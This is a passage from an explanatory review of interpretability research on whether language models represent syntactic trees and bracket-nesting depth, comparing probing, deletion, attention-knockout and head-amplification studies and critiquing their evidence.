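The most readable relations mostly involve set phrases and a few function words, such as "as well as", the auxiliary in a passive ("was eaten") and the "there" in "there is". Links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", are among the least readable. Frequency doesn't explain the gap, since the data for choosing the best layer contained 293 of these clause links and 286 passive auxiliaries.

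On average, the score drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. The researchers modelled this as

UASL = a + b ln δ

where δ is the linear distance and b is negative, so each doubling of the distance costs the same number of points. This fits negation and auxiliaries almost perfectly. It fits badly for clauses that serve as the object of a verb, as in "I think he needs cookies", because there the score hardly falls with distance at all. These links cover the widest range of distances in the data. A probe that read only closeness could not produce a flat line like that, so this relation is some of the better evidence that the probe picks up something more abstract.

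Distance also isn't the only thing that separates the relations. The other factor is how varied the heads are, which Vigneaux and colleagues measure with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ Σ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often word x is the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity between two words, from 0 to 1. Suppose a relation has two heads, "eat" and "devour", each used half the time. If they are treated as completely unlike, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for each word, and H drops to 0.15 bits, close to the 0 bits it would be if "eat" were the only head.

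They then predicted each relation's score from three numbers: the average logarithm of its linear distance, the spread of that logarithm, and the variety of its heads. They also ran the analysis on a version of RoBERTa that had trained on sentences with the words in random order:

| | BERT-base | Trained on shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| UUAS | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Effect of average log distance | −0.252 | −0.002 |
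| Effect of spread in log distance | +0.163 | −0.060 |
| Effect of each extra bit of head variety | −0.082 | +0.014 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.736 | 0.195 |

For BERT-base, doubling the typical distance lowered a relation's score by about 17 points, and each extra bit of head variety lowered it by about 8. A wider spread of distances raised the score, probably because such a relation has many short links as well as a few very long ones. All three effects had the same sign in the other four normal models. Variety among the dependents had no similarly significant effect.

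Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head variety as a limit on how abstract the model's representation of syntax is. If the subject relation were fully abstract, it would look the same for every verb, and a probe would find it as easily with varied verbs as with similar ones. This interpretation is plausible, but the limit could also come from the probe, which has to fit one linear map to all of those heads.

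The shuffled model shows that neither the treebank nor the scoring method produces the pattern by itself, but it is weaker evidence on whether probes read syntax or word order. Linking each word to the next recovers nearly half of the links in this kind of text. The probe recovered only 9.3% from the shuffled model's vectors, so it evidently couldn't even find neighbouring words. Shuffling removed usable word order along with syntax, so the comparison can't separate the two.

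### Do models with better trees have better grammar?

If probes measure a model's knowledge of syntax, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. The usual test is BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in a single respect. One pair is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering topics such as agreement, reflexive pronouns and questions.

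Models do well on BLiMP. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies and found that the best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. Median scores were above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for several topics that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers. They caution that BLiMP covers only phenomena that fit neatly into sentence pairs, and that its averages mix easy and hard cases.

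In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared BLiMP accuracy with probe scores in 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntax probes on newspaper text: the structural probe, its orthogonal variant and a probe that identifies each word's head. Before training, they subtracted each word's context-free vector from its activations to reduce the influence of meaning.

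They also trained a non-syntactic control probe to predict how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe. GloVe is an older set of word vectors that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. If the control predicted BLiMP accuracy as well as the syntax probes did, the general quality of a model's activations could explain the result.

Each model supplied one data point, and the researchers fitted a straight line from probe score to BLiMP accuracy:

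| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

A model that scores ten points higher on the structural probe would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and even that difference could be due to chance. The control probe does about as well as the two best syntax probes.

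Probe scores were also poor predictors of accuracy within individual benchmark topics. For subject–verb agreement, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and far from significant. Among the syntactic probes, the only significant results were for the structural and orthogonal probes on the agreement of reflexive pronouns ("themselves" or "herself"). But the control probe also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which have no obvious connection to GloVe distances. Agarwal and colleagues therefore give little weight to any single significant result.

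However, the overall result doesn't establish that there is no relationship. The structural probe's figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.28, and with only 32 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.1 to nearly 0.6. The models also aren't 32 independent cases, because they come from a few families, including five Llamas and four sizes of GPT-2. And most overall BLiMP scores fall between roughly 78% and 86%, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict.

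The researchers also compared probe results with test results within individual models, using four of the hardest sets. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb has to agree with "prints", so the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". If the model relied on the tree, it should tend to pass when the probe recovers this link and fail when it doesn't. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models.

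That is about what we would expect if the outcomes were unrelated. If a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model independently passes 60% of pairs, they will agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The score for the whole tree, UUAS, was hardly more useful. In only 8 of the 67 sets did at least five models have a significantly higher UUAS for the pairs they passed than for the pairs they failed.

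This is better evidence than the comparison between models, but the probe measures the link too late in the 21 of 32 models that process text from left to right. These models choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates" at the word "vase", before either verb has entered the input. The probe uses the vector at "aggravate", which the model computes only afterwards, so a correct or missing link there can't have affected the choice. A fairer test would probe for the subject at the word before the verb.

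Agarwal and colleagues' negative finding doesn't settle whether models use the structure that probes find, although they suggest it preempts the question. If all 32 models used tree distances to find the subject, and all represented them well enough to do so, their BLiMP scores would differ for other reasons, such as how well they know rare words, and the correlation with probe scores could be zero. A strong correlation wouldn't have proved use either, because more training data could improve the trees and the grammar separately.

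The results undermine the use of a probe score as a measure of how good a model's grammar is. Finding out whether a particular model uses its trees requires an intervention experiment, and only 19% of the studies Graichen and colleagues reviewed included one.

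## Does deleting the depth signal stop a model matching brackets?

Three studies from 2026 deleted the depth signal from small trained networks and reached different conclusions. Singh's *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* found that deleting one direction makes the model get nearly every string wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that deleting depth makes almost no difference. Jiang's *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting a single direction can't support either conclusion, because the depth is still readable afterwards.

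These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three sets of models performed different tasks and the deletions took place at different points in the computation.

### One direction from the final activations

Singh used much the same set-up as Tiwari and colleagues, with one-layer transformers that predict every possible next symbol in the Shuffle languages, where brackets of different types may cross. A closer is possible whenever at least one bracket of its type is open, so the model only has to determine whether each type's count of open brackets is zero. The trained models predicted the possible next symbols perfectly on validation strings.

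A linear probe for the depth of one bracket type has a row of weights for each possible depth. Singh took the direction that accounts for most of those weights (the top singular vector) and deleted it from the model's final activations, first a quarter of it and eventually all of it. Singh then passed the altered activations straight to the decoder, the linear map that produces the model's output.

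With six bracket types, deleting the depth signal cut the share of strings the model predicted entirely correctly to nearly 0%. Deleting random directions had no effect. The share of correct positions fell much less, partly because a single error makes the whole string count as wrong. If a model gets 90% of positions right and its errors are independent, it gets all 30 positions of a string right only about 4% of the time.

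The errors here probably weren't independent. For each closer, the decoder computes a weighted sum of the final activations and allows the closer if the result passes a threshold. Some direction in those activations must therefore encode whether the count of open brackets of that type is above zero, and a depth probe trained on the same activations is likely to find a direction close to it. Without that direction, the decoder would give much the same answer for that closer at every position. Any string that uses the bracket type has positions where such a bracket is open and positions where none is, so at least one answer would be wrong.

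The experiment shows that the decoder uses the direction the probe found. It is weaker evidence that the model counts, because a direction that encoded only whether the depth was zero could produce the same collapse. Singh also infers that the activations contain no other encoding of depth that could compensate for the loss. That doesn't follow, because the decoder's weights are fixed, so it couldn't switch to another encoding even if one existed.

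The random control is also rather easy to pass. In 64 dimensions, a random direction has an average squared overlap of only 1/64 with the direction the decoder reads, so deleting it should do very little. Jiang used a stricter control, choosing random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Deleting them removed at most 0.4% of a model's accuracy above chance, so where deleting the probe's direction did damage, the damage wasn't due to how much the activations varied along it.

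### Blocking the link to the open bracket

Sharma and colleagues used true Dyck languages, so their models had to predict the right type of closing bracket. Their transformers had two layers with one head each, and the strings had 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. Harder versions had up to 40 types and a maximum depth of 18. They mainly measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets, where the base models scored between 98.2% and 100%.

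The head in the second layer usually behaved as Yao and colleagues' construction would suggest, putting 98% or more of its attention on the bracket at the top of the stack. Evenly spread attention would have put about 1.3% there. To test whether the model needs this link, the researchers used attention knockout. They set the link's attention score to minus infinity before the head turned its scores into weights, so the link got no weight. After `([{}`, for example, they would block the link from `}` back to `[`.

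Blocking the link to the top of the stack lowered accuracy on the harder languages by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

The concentrated attention and the tiny effect of knocking out random links favour the view that the model looks up a single bracket. The large drop alone wouldn't prove this, because the uniform-attention model that Wen and colleagues describe sums contributions from every bracket, and losing the open bracket's contribution would also make its answer wrong. The knockout also doesn't show how the head finds the right bracket, which could partly depend on depth.

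The researchers used activation patching to find where information about the bracket type reaches the position at which the model chooses a closer. They replaced an opener with one of a different type and kept the cases in which the model then chose the wrong closer. At that position, they copied vectors from the original run into the altered one. Copying the vector from any point before the second layer's attention corrected essentially none of the cases, while copying it from just after that attention corrected all of them.

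As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, the perfect repair was guaranteed because nothing after that point uses information from other positions. The failure before that point is more informative because it means the first layer had not already moved the bracket type to the position where it is needed.

Another training run reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. As in Wen and colleagues' experiments, training the same architecture on the same task produced more than one solution.

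### Deleting depth and distance after the lookup

Deleting the depth signal from the same models had no measurable effect on accuracy in the harder languages, although the depth probe there explained between 71% and 89% of the variation in depth. Sharma and colleagues also deleted the directions used by a structural probe for tree distance between brackets, and compared this with deleting equally many random directions:

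| Directions deleted, out of 64 | Accuracy lost, distance probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

(With all 64 deleted, nothing is left in either case.)

Deleting random directions does more damage, probably because the model needs many directions to distinguish 20 closers in its output, and a random direction overlaps a little with most of them. The distance probe's directions apparently don't overlap with those directions, at least when only a few of the probe's directions are deleted.

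The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' claim that this rules out the possibility that the model uses distance but spreads it over too many dimensions for a small deletion to catch. At 16 and 32 directions, the damage varied widely, with standard deviations at least as large as the average losses. In the base model, the distance probe's predictions were also worse than a constant guess at the average distance (an R² of −0.17), so its directions may never have held much of the distance information.

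*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of random control. Its rule is that if random deletions do at least as much damage as the targeted one, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. Such a result wouldn't show that the model doesn't use it.

Sharma and colleagues also found that a probe on the residual stream could identify the bracket type at the top of the stack with 100% accuracy, but deleting the direction the probe found reduced the model's accuracy far less than blocking the attention link did. They take this to mean that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But a head can affect the prediction only by writing to the residual stream, so the bracket type has to be there when the model chooses a closing bracket. More likely, the deletion left much of the type information in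 place.

### The refit check

Jiang tested for this problem by training a new probe after each deletion. The models were four-layer networks, including transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and Mamba, a newer recurrent design. Jiang trained them to output the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10, on Dyck-2 strings. Two other tasks had no brackets. In parity, the model outputs whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. In the other task, it tracks how a series of moves has rearranged three items.

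In the first layer of the Dyck transformer, the original probe predicted depth with 100% accuracy. After Jiang deleted the direction that probe used, a new probe trained on the altered activations also reached 100%. Across 15 combinations of task and architecture, with four training runs each, 58 of the 60 new probes came within two percentage points of the original probe's accuracy. New probes also regained accuracy when Jiang deleted every direction the original probe used to tell the labels apart, instead of just one.

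Jiang's explanation uses a vector with two coordinates. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as

h = (y, y)

and the probe happens to read the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without any loss. What happens to the model depends on which copy its later layers use. If they use the first, the model fails even though y is still available. If they use the second, the model is unaffected even though it needs y. In neither case does the result show whether the model could do without y.

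*LEACE* (2023) shows that a label is unrecoverable by every linear probe if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the label. In the example, the averages for y = 0 and y = 1 are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Deleting the first coordinate moves the second average to (0, 1), so they still differ. Deleting the single direction (1, 1), which joins the averages, makes both of them (0, 0).

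Most probes penalise large weights, and such a probe would find the direction (1, 1) by itself in this simple case. It often won't when the activations contain other information too. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, analyse vectors of the form

h = (S + N, N)

where S is the signal and N is unrelated noise of the same size. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives S exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). After that direction is gone, what remains is proportional to S + 2N. A new probe can still explain a fifth of the variation in S from this, because the deletion removed the combination that the probe used, and the signal also lies partly along other directions.

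Jiang's results include both kinds of error that the two-coordinate example predicts. On Dyck strings, deleting one direction lowered the model's accuracy by nearly a third, while the new probe lost no accuracy. On the two tasks without brackets, deleting more than one direction showed that most of the models use what the probe reads. Deleting only one lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that they don't use it.

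A direction can also be a bad target for deletion because the activations barely vary along it. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to the same spread before training a probe. When they convert the probe back to the original scale, coordinates that hardly vary get large weights. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction removed 0.02% of the model's accuracy above chance, while a much larger deletion at about the same depth in the network removed 89%.

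### Iterative nullspace projection

To remove more of the information, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, devised mainly to remove gender from word vectors. For nesting depth, it works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to read depth from the activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and delete its direction as well.
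4. Repeat until a new probe can do no better than guessing.

Jiang then deleted the whole collection of directions from one layer while the model was running, and let the later layers work with what remained. The comparison was with equally many random directions in the same layer. The loss is

(normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance)

so a loss of 1 means that the model has fallen to guessing. These are the results for Dyck-2 with 32 of the 128 directions deleted, at the first layer where depth is easy to read:

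| Model | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The transformer's result is clear. The GRU and especially the LSTM are harder to judge, because random deletions also hurt them.

In every Dyck model, a new probe could still do better than guessing after the deletions. Jiang stopped after deleting 100 directions, when a new probe still identified the transformer's depth 31.4% of the time. A guess based only on position in the string is right 24.2% of the time, compared with the 9.1% expected by chance if all 11 depths were equally likely, so not much readable depth was left in the transformer. But deleting 100 random directions also lowered its performance by 0.59, against 0.93 for the probe's directions, so comparing the two is less useful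 at 100 directions than at 32.

The method also tends to delete more than it needs to. Depth has 11 possible values here, and the differences between 11 average vectors lie in at most ten dimensions. By the condition in *LEACE*, removing ten well-chosen directions would therefore be enough to stop any linear probe from predicting depth in the data used to choose them. Iterative projection instead removes whatever direction each new probe finds, and may delete much other information too.

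The same thing happens with syntax. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated some of Elazar and colleagues' tests on BERT, with the words left visible in its input. Before any deletion, BERT identified the words with 94.1% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy after the researchers removed the type of dependency link:

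| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after as many random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Iterative projection destroyed nearly everything, so its result isn't evidence about dependency labels in particular. The LEACE result is evidence that BERT uses information about these labels, or something closely tied to it, when it identifies a word. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had similarly found that a single projection based on class averages hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and disturbed the other relations between words less.

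Deleting random directions doesn't control for the loss of other information correlated with depth. Elazar and colleagues use a second check for this, in which they give the deleted labels back to the model, retrain its last step, and see whether its accuracy recovers. If it doesn't, the deletion removed something else that mattered. Jiang's bracket experiments rely on the random control, so part of the transformer's drop in performance could come from losing information about other properties that vary with depth, such as position.

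The number of deleted directions also doesn't measure how widely a model spreads the information. Jin and colleagues prove this with their two-coordinate example. If the vector is (S, N), the method stops after one deletion. If it is (S + N, N), the method needs two, and by then it has also deleted N. The two vectors contain the same information, since either can be computed from the other. Jiang's explanation that wider models need more deletions because they store a value "more redundantly" is therefore doubtful.

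All of these methods block only linear probes. In Ravfogel and colleagues' test, a linear classifier could no longer tell male-associated words from female-associated ones after 35 rounds, but a small neural network still could, with 85% accuracy. A transformer's feed-forward layers aren't linear, so they might also recover what a linear probe can't. Something similar may have happened in one of Jiang's Mamba models. After 23 deletions, a new probe for parity was only 51.4% accurate, where chance is 50%, but the model solved the task as well as before.

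### Why the three studies disagree

| | Singh | Sharma and colleagues | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must output | Whether each bracket type can close | The next bracket, including the right closer | The nesting depth |
| What the researchers deleted | One depth direction | Depth directions, and 2 to 64 distance directions | One depth direction, then up to 100 |
| Where | After the only layer | After the last layer | At the first layer where depth is easy to read |
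| New probe afterwards | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Effect of deleting depth | Nearly every string wrong | Almost none | Large |

The models had to output different things, which explains much of the disagreement. Jiang's models had to output depth itself, so they had to use it. Their large losses are good evidence that deleting one direction is an unreliable test, but they don't show that a model trained to match brackets uses depth. Singh's models had to output a set of yes-or-no answers that follow directly from the counts. Sharma and colleagues' models used depth, at most, to find the right opening bracket.

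Jiang also compared what models store when they read the same strings but learn different tasks. One group learned to output the type of bracket at the top of the stack, and another learned to output the depth. Jiang then used linear probes to read the top bracket's type from both groups, on strings selected so that neither the bracket counts nor the last four brackets revealed it. In the third of the transformer's four layers, the probe was right 96.1% of the time for models trained on bracket types and 54.3% for models trained on depth, where chance is 50%. A model that only has to count apparently stores little about the type of bracket at the top of the stack.

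Where the deletion happens matters just as much. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the last block, and apparently deleted the directions there too. By that point, the head in the second layer has already found the opener and copied its type. Even if the model had used depth to find the opener, as in Yao and colleagues' construction, deleting depth afterwards could hardly affect the choice of closer.

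Depth could still help with other predictions at that stage. The program that generated the training data always closed a bracket after a string reached its maximum depth, and it could end a string only when no brackets were open. But the researchers' main measure scores only closing brackets, so it wouldn't detect a mistake about whether to open another bracket or end the string.

Sharma and colleagues ran one test on the lookup itself, removing the probes' directions from the queries and keys in the second layer and recomputing the attention. The head's attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also had a strong effect. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this geometry. That is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that depth and distance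 can be decoded but have no causal role.

This test has weaknesses too. The researchers compared the drops with the weak effects of the earlier deletions, not with removing equally many random dimensions from the queries and keys. Random deletions did a lot of damage in the residual stream, so they might here too. The directions came from probes on the last block's output, but the second layer's queries and keys are computed from the first layer's output. Jiang warns against probing one set of activations and changing another, because a direction may not mean the same thing in both.

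Jiang's results for single directions show that the effect of a deletion can depend heavily on the layer. In a pretrained 24-layer Mamba model, fine-tuned to output depth, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but deleting its direction there removed only 0.7% of the accuracy above chance. Four layers earlier, the same kind of deletion removed 46% on average, though this varied a lot between training runs. Testing only the layer where depth is easiest to read could therefore miss that the model needs it.

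The number of directions matters because an answer with more possible values can take more directions to represent. With two bracket types, one direction can separate the average vectors for the possible stack tops, but with 20 types it can take up to 19. That would explain why Jiang found large losses from deleting one direction in models trained to output the top of a two-type stack, while Sharma and colleagues found only a small effect from deleting the top-of-stack direction in their models.

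None of the three studies included the most direct test, which would delete depth from the vectors entering the layer where the lookup happens, in a model trained to choose the right closer. The deletion should make the average vectors for all depths equal, and a new probe should confirm that depth is no longer readable. If the head then no longer found the right opener, and equally large random deletions had little effect, that would be good evidence that the model uses depth to match brackets, which a deletion after the lookup can't provide.

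### The same test with subjects and verbs

Sharma and colleagues also tried their approach on a small artificial version of subject–verb agreement. Each sentence had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases with nouns that were randomly singular or plural, and a final marker where the model had to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. A two-layer transformer of the same design was right at least 99.2% of the time, however many attractors there were.

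In three of four training runs, blocking the link from the verb marker to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer's attention, and the model failed only when the researchers blocked the link in both layers. Patching produced complete recovery after the second layer's attention and none at the start, as it did for brackets.

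The researchers present this as the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. The attention results do carry over, but the rest of the argument is weaker. One probe read the subject's grammatical number, which the model obviously needs, with at least 99% accuracy. Another read how many attractors a sentence contained, which the task never requires, but it worked only on sentences like those it had trained on. The pilot therefore has no case where an intervention shows that a model doesn't use a syntactic signal it could plausibly use.

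The task may not require syntax either. If the subject is always the first noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet", a head that attends to the first noun would find the subject despite any number of attractors. Blocking the head's attention to the subject would then do as much damage as it would in a model that computes the tree.

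## Do pretrained models match brackets with a stack, an average or many partial rules?

Most of the models in the three deletion studies were trained on little besides bracket strings. For a model trained on code or web text, closing brackets is only a small part of predicting the next token, so a cruder method may be enough. Researchers have looked inside several such models and described three mechanisms: an average over the context, many partly reliable components, and a stack.

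A transformer could write the depth or the stack into the residual stream at every token for later tokens to read. Or it could work out the nesting afresh, from the brackets alone, at the token where a closer has to come next. Probes can't distinguish these two methods, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position and so will compute a depth at every token even if no later token reads it.

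### An average over the context

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the search easier by training transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others and a person can follow the connections.

One of their 20 test tasks is to close a list. After `[1, 2, 3` the model should predict `]`, and after `[[1, 2, 3` it should predict `]]`. To find the responsible part of the model, they froze as many components as possible at their average values while keeping the loss on the task low. After some tidying by hand, they were left with a circuit that works like this:

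1. The embedding of `[` switches on three channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 combines those channels into one value. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so every position gets the same attention and the head returns the average of that value over the context. It writes this average into another channel at every token.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query and turns it into a yes-or-no answer. If the average is high enough, the head writes a signal for `]]`.

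The last step relies on an attention sink, a constant that competes with the tokens for attention but contributes nothing to the output. With a single token of score x and a sink of strength s, the token's weight is

1 / (1 + e^(s − x))

which climbs from near 0 to near 1 as x passes s. In flat lists the sink takes nearly all the weight and the head stays silent.

Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction also starts with a uniform average, but it subtracts closers and then cancels the division by length. The sparse model's circuit, as Gao and colleagues describe it, does neither. They call the result the nesting depth, but it is closer to the share of tokens in the context that are opening brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.08 (an invented number, like the token counts below):

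| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | `]]` | `]` |

The long nested list has exactly the same average as the short flat one, so no choice of threshold gets both right.

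Both errors occurred in practice. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. When the researchers made nested lists longer, the full model, with nothing frozen, started to close them with a single `]`. The failures followed the shrinking value in the depth channel.

This is better evidence than a circuit's agreement with the model on familiar inputs, which Friedman and colleagues showed can be misleading. Here the researchers used the description of the circuit to predict which new inputs would make the model fail.

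Gao and colleagues report that ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, but they report this only for the dilution error, not for stray brackets in comments. This only suggests that dense models average too, since long lists could be hard for other reasons. Hahn's result for soft attention already implies that one bracket's influence can fade as the context grows.

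A three-step summary also makes the circuit look more self-contained than it is. Layer 3 contains a second head that does much the same thing as the one in layer 2. The researchers removed the layer 3 head and compensated by rescaling. The six channels in the description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out add another 1,217.

The layer 2 head writes its average at every token, but the layer 4 head takes its query from the current token only. On this description, the model recomputes the average directly from the brackets each time rather than looking up a depth it stored earlier.

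### Bracket counts in real Python

Brackets in a Python comment don't affect the code's nesting, so a model that counts them makes a mistake. But its count would match the labels that Jiang used to extend the refit experiments to real code, because those labels include brackets in comments and strings. They come from scanning Python functions character by character, adding one at `(`, `[` or `{` and subtracting one at any closing bracket. Each token's label is the count at its last non-space character. In `print("(")`, the count reaches 2 at the bracket inside the quotation marks and ends at 1, although no bracket is left open in the code.

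Jiang therefore calls the task bracket counting rather than nesting depth, and treats it as a side observation. The labels are also very uneven. Only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 stretches of code, and a larger sample contained none of the others.

With labels like these, ordinary accuracy is not very informative. If 70% of tokens had a count of 0, a model that always answered 0 would be right 70% of the time. With seven possible values, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each value, would be only 14%. In Jiang's experiments the two measures differ by as much as 55 percentage points.

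A more basic problem is that this task can't show whether a pretrained model used a count to close brackets before it was fine-tuned. Jiang fine-tuned a 130-million-parameter Mamba and a 160-million-parameter Pythia (from an openly released family of language models) to output the count. As with Jiang's depth models, the task forces them to compute one. It can still show where a fine-tuned model holds its count.

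### Many components that are each partly right

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven pretrained models without further training, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to three models with about 7 billion. Each prompt ends in an unfinished line of Python, such as `print(819`, `print(str(819` or `print(str(str(str(819`, which the model must complete with one to four closing brackets. All seven models' tokenisers have a single token for each of these four answers, so the model must choose the number of brackets in one prediction.

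| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 XL's accuracy falls from perfect with two brackets to zero with three, which shouldn't happen in a model with a working counter. The format may explain part of the drop. Rai and colleagues note that models hardly ever succeed when they split the answer, for example by starting with `))` and leaving another `))` to add.

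To see what each component contributes, they multiplied the output of every attention head at the last token by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. A head counts as correct if it gives the right answer a higher score than the other three. They did the same for individual neurons in the feed-forward layers.

In CodeLlama, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy on exactly one of the four versions of the task, six reached it on two, and one (head 0 in layer 30) reached it on all four. That head was almost 100% accurate, while the full model averaged 96%.

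The 27 heads that manage one version of the task could do so without tracking anything. A head that always favours `)` will be right whenever one bracket is needed and wrong whenever more are needed. Rai and colleagues' precision figures are consistent with this, since most components also raise the score of an answer when it is wrong.

A fixed preference can't explain the results of head 0 in layer 30, because no fixed preference is right on all four versions. The comparison with the full model slightly favors the head, though, because the head only has to rank four tokens, while the model's answer has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary. The researchers also picked this head from more than a thousand.

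It also isn't clear how the head determines how many brackets are needed. Rai and colleagues report that it attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open, which is `print` in all four versions. But the model computes the vector at `print` before it reaches any `str`, so for a given number in the prompt, this vector is the same whether one bracket or four will be needed. The query at the last token probably depends on the depth, but a query only sets the attention weights. The difference between the four answers must therefore come from the smaller share of attention that goes to other tokens.

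A single neuron is more limited because it adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by a number m that depends on the input. If v raises the score of `))))` and lowers that of `)`, a positive m favours `))))` and a negative m favours `)`. One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama works like this, with an average m of 1.29 when four brackets are needed and −1.04 when one is. It works only for those two cases, and it also raises the score of `)))` whenever it raises that of `))))`.

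### Strengthening the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues attribute the errors to unreliable components outweighing reliable ones. If so, amplifying the reliable ones should reduce the errors. They ranked the heads by how many versions of the task each handled and how selectively it promoted the right answer. Then they multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 2, at every token and for every version of the task.

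In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy on three brackets from 0% to 100%, and strengthening ten raised it to nearly 100% on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on everything, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Strengthening neurons instead did little, especially in the smaller models.

Accuracy stayed almost perfect on prompts that need one or two brackets, whereas strengthening the heads should have lowered it there if they simply favoured longer answers. So these heads, taken together, carry information about the number of open brackets that GPT-2 XL normally fails to use. The result doesn't show that the unmodified model relies on these heads when it answers correctly. Testing that would require deleting them.

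In Pythia 6.9B, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy on four brackets to nearly 100%. Deleting either set alone might well have no effect, because the other could compensate.

The gains may also depend on the prompts. The test questions follow the same template as the questions used to choose the heads, with only the number changed, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, strengthening 20 heads raised Llama 2's score from 11.6% to 17.1% but changed CodeLlama's and Pythia's by no more than a point.

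Strengthening heads that matter for the task can lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave nearly 100% accuracy on four brackets. When the researchers also strengthened five heads that patching had identified at earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 4%. Those five heads pass information between tokens, and later layers presumably depend on receiving it at its usual strength.

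### A stack in Pythia-1B

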